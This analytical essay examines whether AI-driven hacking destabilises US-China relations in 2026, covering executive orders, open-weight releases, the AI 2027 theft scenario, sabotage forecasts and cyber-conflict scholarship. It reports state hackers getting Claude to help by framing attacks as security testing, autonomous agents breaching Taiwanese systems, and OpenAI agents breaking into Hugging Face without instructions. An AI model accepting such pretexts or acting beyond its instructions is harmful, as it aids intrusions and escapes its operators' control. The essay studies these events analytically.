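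The comparison with uranium miners is too generous to the government, because miners can look up the rules. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that export law is a strained fit for the June directive, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to something that does not exist yet, such as a model's future answers, is not a "release" of technology. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

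The prediction about open-source AI has so far failed. Companies have kept releasing strong open-weight models. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI. American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk in a November report, covered by The Record, and proposed barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they also wanted more American open models, so they objected to the models' Chinese origin rather than to open weights. The NSA's September advisory about Chinese AI companies, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), was about distillation instead. The NSA accused the companies of training their own models on the answers of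 American ones.

Alexander expected companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to come under pressure to hold back releases until they were sure that nobody could jailbreak the models into hacking. There are faint signs of this pressure. Willison noted that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the weights of its GLM 5.4 this autumn until it had completed "necessary safety hardening", though that phrase could refer to any kind of misuse. But restrictions on closed models may help open ones. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, asked how anyone could build a company around a model that the government might turn off tomorrow, and suggested that one result would be more open source.

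Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), published the day before the government's directive, predicts that open-source AI will be banned "after the first warning shot", unless it becomes too expensive first. By a warning shot he means a disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid of AI as they were of terrorism after 9/11 or of COVID in March 2020. Nothing in 2026 comes close to that, so continued open-weight releases are consistent with this prediction, though they count against his earlier one, in which mastery of cyberwarfare was supposed to be enough.

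The argument that Alexander expected to hurt the pause movement did appear, and it worked against a policy much milder than a pause. Trump had planned to sign his order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The version he signed in June gave the government 30 days with a new model instead of the earlier draft's 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The experts who wrote in support of Anthropic similarly warned against taking tools away from defenders while America's adversaries were advancing. Even Warner, who wanted mandatory testing, said America "does need to win the AI race", as quoted in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

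Still, it's hard to blame hacking for this. The argument about winning the race is older than Mythos, and Trump was worried about America's lead in AI generally, not about Chinese AI hacking. The alarm also helped people who want to restrict AI, not only those who want to go faster. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a limited power to restrict models temporarily. But supporters of a pause want to slow the training of new models, and the measures the administration took in June only control who may use a finished model and when.

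The prediction about biosafety remains unproven. The executive order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The August framework might be broader, but outsiders can't tell because its text hasn't been published. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that make significant advances in "areas relevant to national security", which could include biology, but this is a company's commitment rather than a rule.

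Rules that do cover biology mostly came earlier and for other reasons. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it listed both biological weapons and hacking among the dangers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers both. Alexander hoped that hacking would force governments to build a system they could later use against bioweapons. The United States already had a modest system that covered both, but gave it up and then built a new one around hacking alone. The new testing arrangements could be extended to biology fairly easily, but the administration would first have to change its definition of a dangerous model.

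## Does AI hacking make relations between great powers less stable?

Rival states have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it, so more break-ins alone would not make their relations less stable. AI hacking would have that effect only if it gave one side a reason to strike first or made a dispute over hacking more likely to draw in armed forces. The scenario and Alexander's post describe different ways a crisis could start, and only the scenario's depends on hacking.

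### Theft and retaliation

In mid-2026 of the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese intelligence steps up its plans to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. It may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. They wait, and China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but by then 40% of China's AI computing power is in a single development zone with no outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

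For events to go this way, the weights must be valuable enough to fight over and poorly enough protected to be stolen. The victim must discover the theft, know who did it and decide to hit back. Then the conflict has to spread from datacenters to ships and aircraft, and AI 2027 explains this step least. In the scenario, Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026, before the theft, to cancel the West's advantage in chips. In August 2027 the hawks among them urge action again, because Taiwan's TSMC still makes over 80% of American AI chips.

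By that August, American officials' bigger worry is whether AI could become so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". For that to happen, an attacker would have to disable many military systems at once, including isolated ones, and keep them disabled long enough to take advantage. In the scenario, officials only raise this as a question, but the fear could be dangerous even if it were mistaken. China, which is behind, proposes arms control to American diplomats without success.

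### The nuclear analogy

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander draws an analogy with nuclear weapons. If America has them and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. If Russia expects America to reach that position next year, it can surrender or gamble on destroying the American program. Once America has the weapons and knows that Russia will soon have them too, it can attack while it is sure to win, or give up its advantage and accept a cold war. Alexander thinks superintelligence would create the same incentives. If America were three months from getting it and China six, China might consider bombing American datacenters. He adds that the danger could push the two countries into a deal.

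This argument assumes that superintelligence is possible and would give a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. It also assumes that both governments believe this before superintelligence exists, and that the one that is behind has some way to stop the leader. Hacking could be one way, but missiles would also work.

The nuclear precedent is less alarming than the logic would suggest. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union neither surrendered nor attacked, but built its own bomb with help from spies. Alexander thinks the logic was sound but says American leaders "weren't psychos". The case also suggests that stealing technology can be an alternative to war, because a state that can catch up by theft has less need to bomb its rival's laboratories, even if the theft itself causes a crisis. In AI 2027, the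 theft provides only temporary relief. DeepCent is still working at half of OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less computing power.

### How much damage does the forecast expect?

Security specialists found theft the most plausible part of the story. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants in an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, and two disagreed. The sample is small, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do.

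They may not predict a crisis well, though, because a government can't retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about. Dean reports that ten participants in a later session gave a 46.9% chance that if a state stole the weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. He raised this estimate slightly for the scenario, in which the company notices the theft at once.

His sabotage estimates are lopsided. The first two rows below give the share of its rival's research speed-up that each side prevents. The last row is the American hacking horizon divided by the Chinese one.

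| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US slows China's AI research by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| China slows US AI research by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| American advantage in hacking horizon | 2.5× | 2.4× | 4× | 50× |

(One of Dean's footnotes gives an example in which China slows American research by 10% in August, which contradicts the 3% in his own data.)

The same ten people estimated that American AI would need an advantage of about 23 to 1 for sabotage to gain the United States an extra month's lead within three months. In the forecast, the United States passes that point only in the last months of 2027, when AI is already making research hundreds of times faster. Without such a speed-up, the United States would need a lead of about 21 months to have a 23-fold advantage, assuming AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. A six-month lead would give it an advantage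 of only about 2.4 to 1.

Even a 40% slowdown would not decide the race. In the scenario, DeepCent's AI makes its research 200 times faster in December 2027. Without American sabotage the figure would be about 333, still a third of OpenBrain's 1,000. On Dean's numbers, sabotage widens a gap that exists mostly for other reasons. He expects the advantage to be temporary, and "tentatively" predicts that during 2028 both sides will approach a limit that favors defense.

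### Why hacking rarely decides conflicts

Most scholars of cyber conflict would find even these estimates high. Thomas Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, defined cyber war as a potentially lethal and political act of force carried out through malicious code, and argued that it had never happened and was unlikely to. Rid (2013) expanded the article into a book of the same name, which described the real threat as espionage, sabotage and subversion. John Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replied that this conclusion depends on how one relates force, violence and lethality. The definition isn't crucial to the question of stability, because stealing Agent-2 would be espionage in Rid's terms and could still start a crisis.

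The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in his 2013 article *The Myth of Cyberwar* that states would struggle to coerce rivals through hacking. A state must convince its rival that it can do serious harm, but if it reveals which flaw it would use, the rival can fix that flaw. If it attacks anonymously, the victim doesn't know whom to give in to. The damage from hacking is also usually temporary, so it matters little unless the attacker follows up with other means, such as military force. Gartzke concluded that cyberwar would mostly benefit states that were already strong.

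AI weakens the point about secrecy, because a state whose models find thousands of zero-days could reveal a few as proof and keep the rest. It may also weaken the point about temporary damage. If the race to superintelligence were close and the winner's advantage permanent, a one-month delay could matter a great deal, and a saboteur wouldn't need to make threats or claim credit. But this second argument works only if Alexander is right about superintelligence.

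Jon Lindsay's 2013 study of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, supports Gartzke's argument. Lindsay found that the operation took planning and intelligence that only a strong state could manage, and that it merely delayed the Iranians.

Lennart Maschmeyer offered a general explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers have to work through the victim's own systems and stay hidden until the damage is done. As he wrote in Lawfare, a victim that discovers them can revoke their access, patch the flaw and remove the malware. This limits how fast hackers can act, how much damage they can do and how well they can control the effects, and improving one of these usually makes the other two worse. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, where hacking should have been most useful because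 a leading cyber power faced a much weaker opponent. He found that it had contributed little to Russia's goals.

Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors and so underrated cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less effective the more important and urgent the attacker's goal is. If so, hacking is a poor tool for a country about to lose the race to superintelligence, because few goals could be more urgent than preventing that loss.

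The best reply is that AI changes how fast hackers can work and how many targets they can attack. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory says that work that once took a state's resources and months of reconnaissance can now be automated and done faster. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that American cyber operations are slow because of an organization built for patience, not because of technology. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, adds that AI agents would be useful even if they were better than people only in speed or scale.

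However, faster attacks may also be harder to control, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without instructions. An operation like that would be a bad way to achieve a precise political goal, but it could easily provoke a foreign government by accident. So even if hacking is unlikely to win conflicts, as Maschmeyer's theory suggests, it could still start them.

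### Attack, defense and slow patching

AI also helps defenders find the flaws they need to fix. This matters for stability because a country with secure systems has less to fear from a rival's lead. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that as both sides put more effort into a contest, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. That is 9 flaws if *p* is 10%, 25 if it is 50%, and about 1 if it is 99%.

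The result depends on defenders fixing everything they find. If they fix only a share *q*, the attacker has 100 × *p* × (1 − *pq*) usable flaws. With *q* at 80%, 20 flaws remain usable even when both sides find all 100. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

Slow patching is therefore the strongest objection to optimism about defense. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that many systems can't be patched, many others aren't, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. It predicts that the short term will be more dangerous, but that defenders will have the advantage in the long term as AI gets better at writing secure software. Ferren, Segal and Doshi likewise write in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that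 AI can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, but can also harden the same software at scale.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic. In his reply to the scenario, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense because developers will use AI to find bugs in their code before they release it. Some flaws will remain, since it is hard to specify what people want a program to do and nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software, but he doesn't expect these flaws to expose critical systems. His main objection is that AI 2027 gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged. He argues that if millions of superintelligent copies can't write secure code, then superintelligence is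 less powerful than the scenario assumes.

Some of his evidence is weak. He relies partly on a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but that trend comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security practices. Kokotajlo answered that defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. He also thinks that offense generally beats defense where AI is concerned, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's forecast for 2028. But Kokotajlo was debating whether people could survive a hostile superintelligence, so the disagreement covers bioweapons and robot armies as well as hacking.

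The dangerous time for relations between the United States and China would be before defense catches up. A government that expects to lose its advantage in hacking within a year has some reason to use it now, much like the nuclear power in Alexander's example. But a temporary advantage in hacking is worth far less than a nuclear monopoly, unless the attacker can turn it into something lasting.

### Could sabotage keep the peace?

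In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and bomb datacenters if those failed. Since every country would know this, none would try. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. On this view, contrary to the usual worry, AI hacking makes the world safer because it gives the country that is behind a way to respond without firing missiles.

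Deterrence of this kind requires the weaker side to be able to sabotage the stronger one, but Dean expects China to slow American research by 5% at most. If he is right, China would have to threaten missile strikes instead, which is the situation Alexander feared. Sabotage can also be hard to attribute. A training run can fail because of an ordinary bug, so the leading country might not realize that anyone had sabotaged it, or might blame a rival for its own mistake. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on what would count as a dangerous project and to build datacenters far from cities. These steps would make retaliation less deadly, but wouldn't help a government work out who had attacked it.

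Their argument is also hard to combine with Buterin's. If defense wins, datacenters become secure against hackers and nobody can deter a bid for superintelligence by hacking it, so it is inconsistent to take comfort in both arguments.

### What states have done so far

States use AI to hack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

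Attackers seem to have used the same trick in Taiwan in July 2026. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a case that the Israeli security firm Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but named no culprit and reported no disruption.

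Anthropic caught the hackers in 2025 because they were using its service, but Dream couldn't tell which model the hackers had used against Taiwan. Lee also cites a Taiwanese firm, TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for part of the work. Hackers who run such models themselves leave no record with an American company. An attack's skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, either. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had found several zero-days in a major security product, and identified two of its members as undergraduates in Hunan. A government that saw only the attack might well have blamed a state.

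Doubtful attribution makes retaliation less likely, because leaders hesitate to strike a country that may be innocent, but it also raises the risk that they will strike the wrong one. So far governments have mostly hesitated, and most of what Lee describes is espionage. Ferren and colleagues are more worried about access to American water, power and transport systems, which they say China keeps in reserve to cause havoc in a war. That could make a crisis over Taiwan much more dangerous. But China has been building this capacity for a decade, so AI can at most have made an existing danger worse.

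China's government is also worried about American AI. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen wrote that such models posed a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks from AI and put the threat to political security first, ahead of hacking. Chen also complained about American export controls and presented China as an open alternative to Western monopoly.

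The article is good evidence that AI hacking has become geopolitically relevant, because a senior official now treats a rival's commercial models as a security threat. It is weaker evidence of instability, because Western agencies had issued similar warnings in June and neither side's warning included a threat to attack.

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. A theft may have happened in secret, and the workshop participants' forecast runs until 2030. China also has less need to steal weights while its companies can train on the outputs of American models, as the National Security Agency accused them of doing in September.

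The events of 2025 and 2026 therefore look like a familiar kind of rivalry. In *Coercion through Cyberspace*, Lindsay and Gartzke apply the stability-instability paradox from nuclear strategy to hacking. Two countries that both fear a major war may feel freer to harm each other in minor ways, so constant hacking can be a sign that the larger peace is holding. That would fit the record so far, in which neither government is known to have moved forces because of an AI-assisted attack. But it is too early to test Alexander's argument, which is about the last months before superintelligence. Even the theft of Agent-2 isn't due in the scenario until February 2027.
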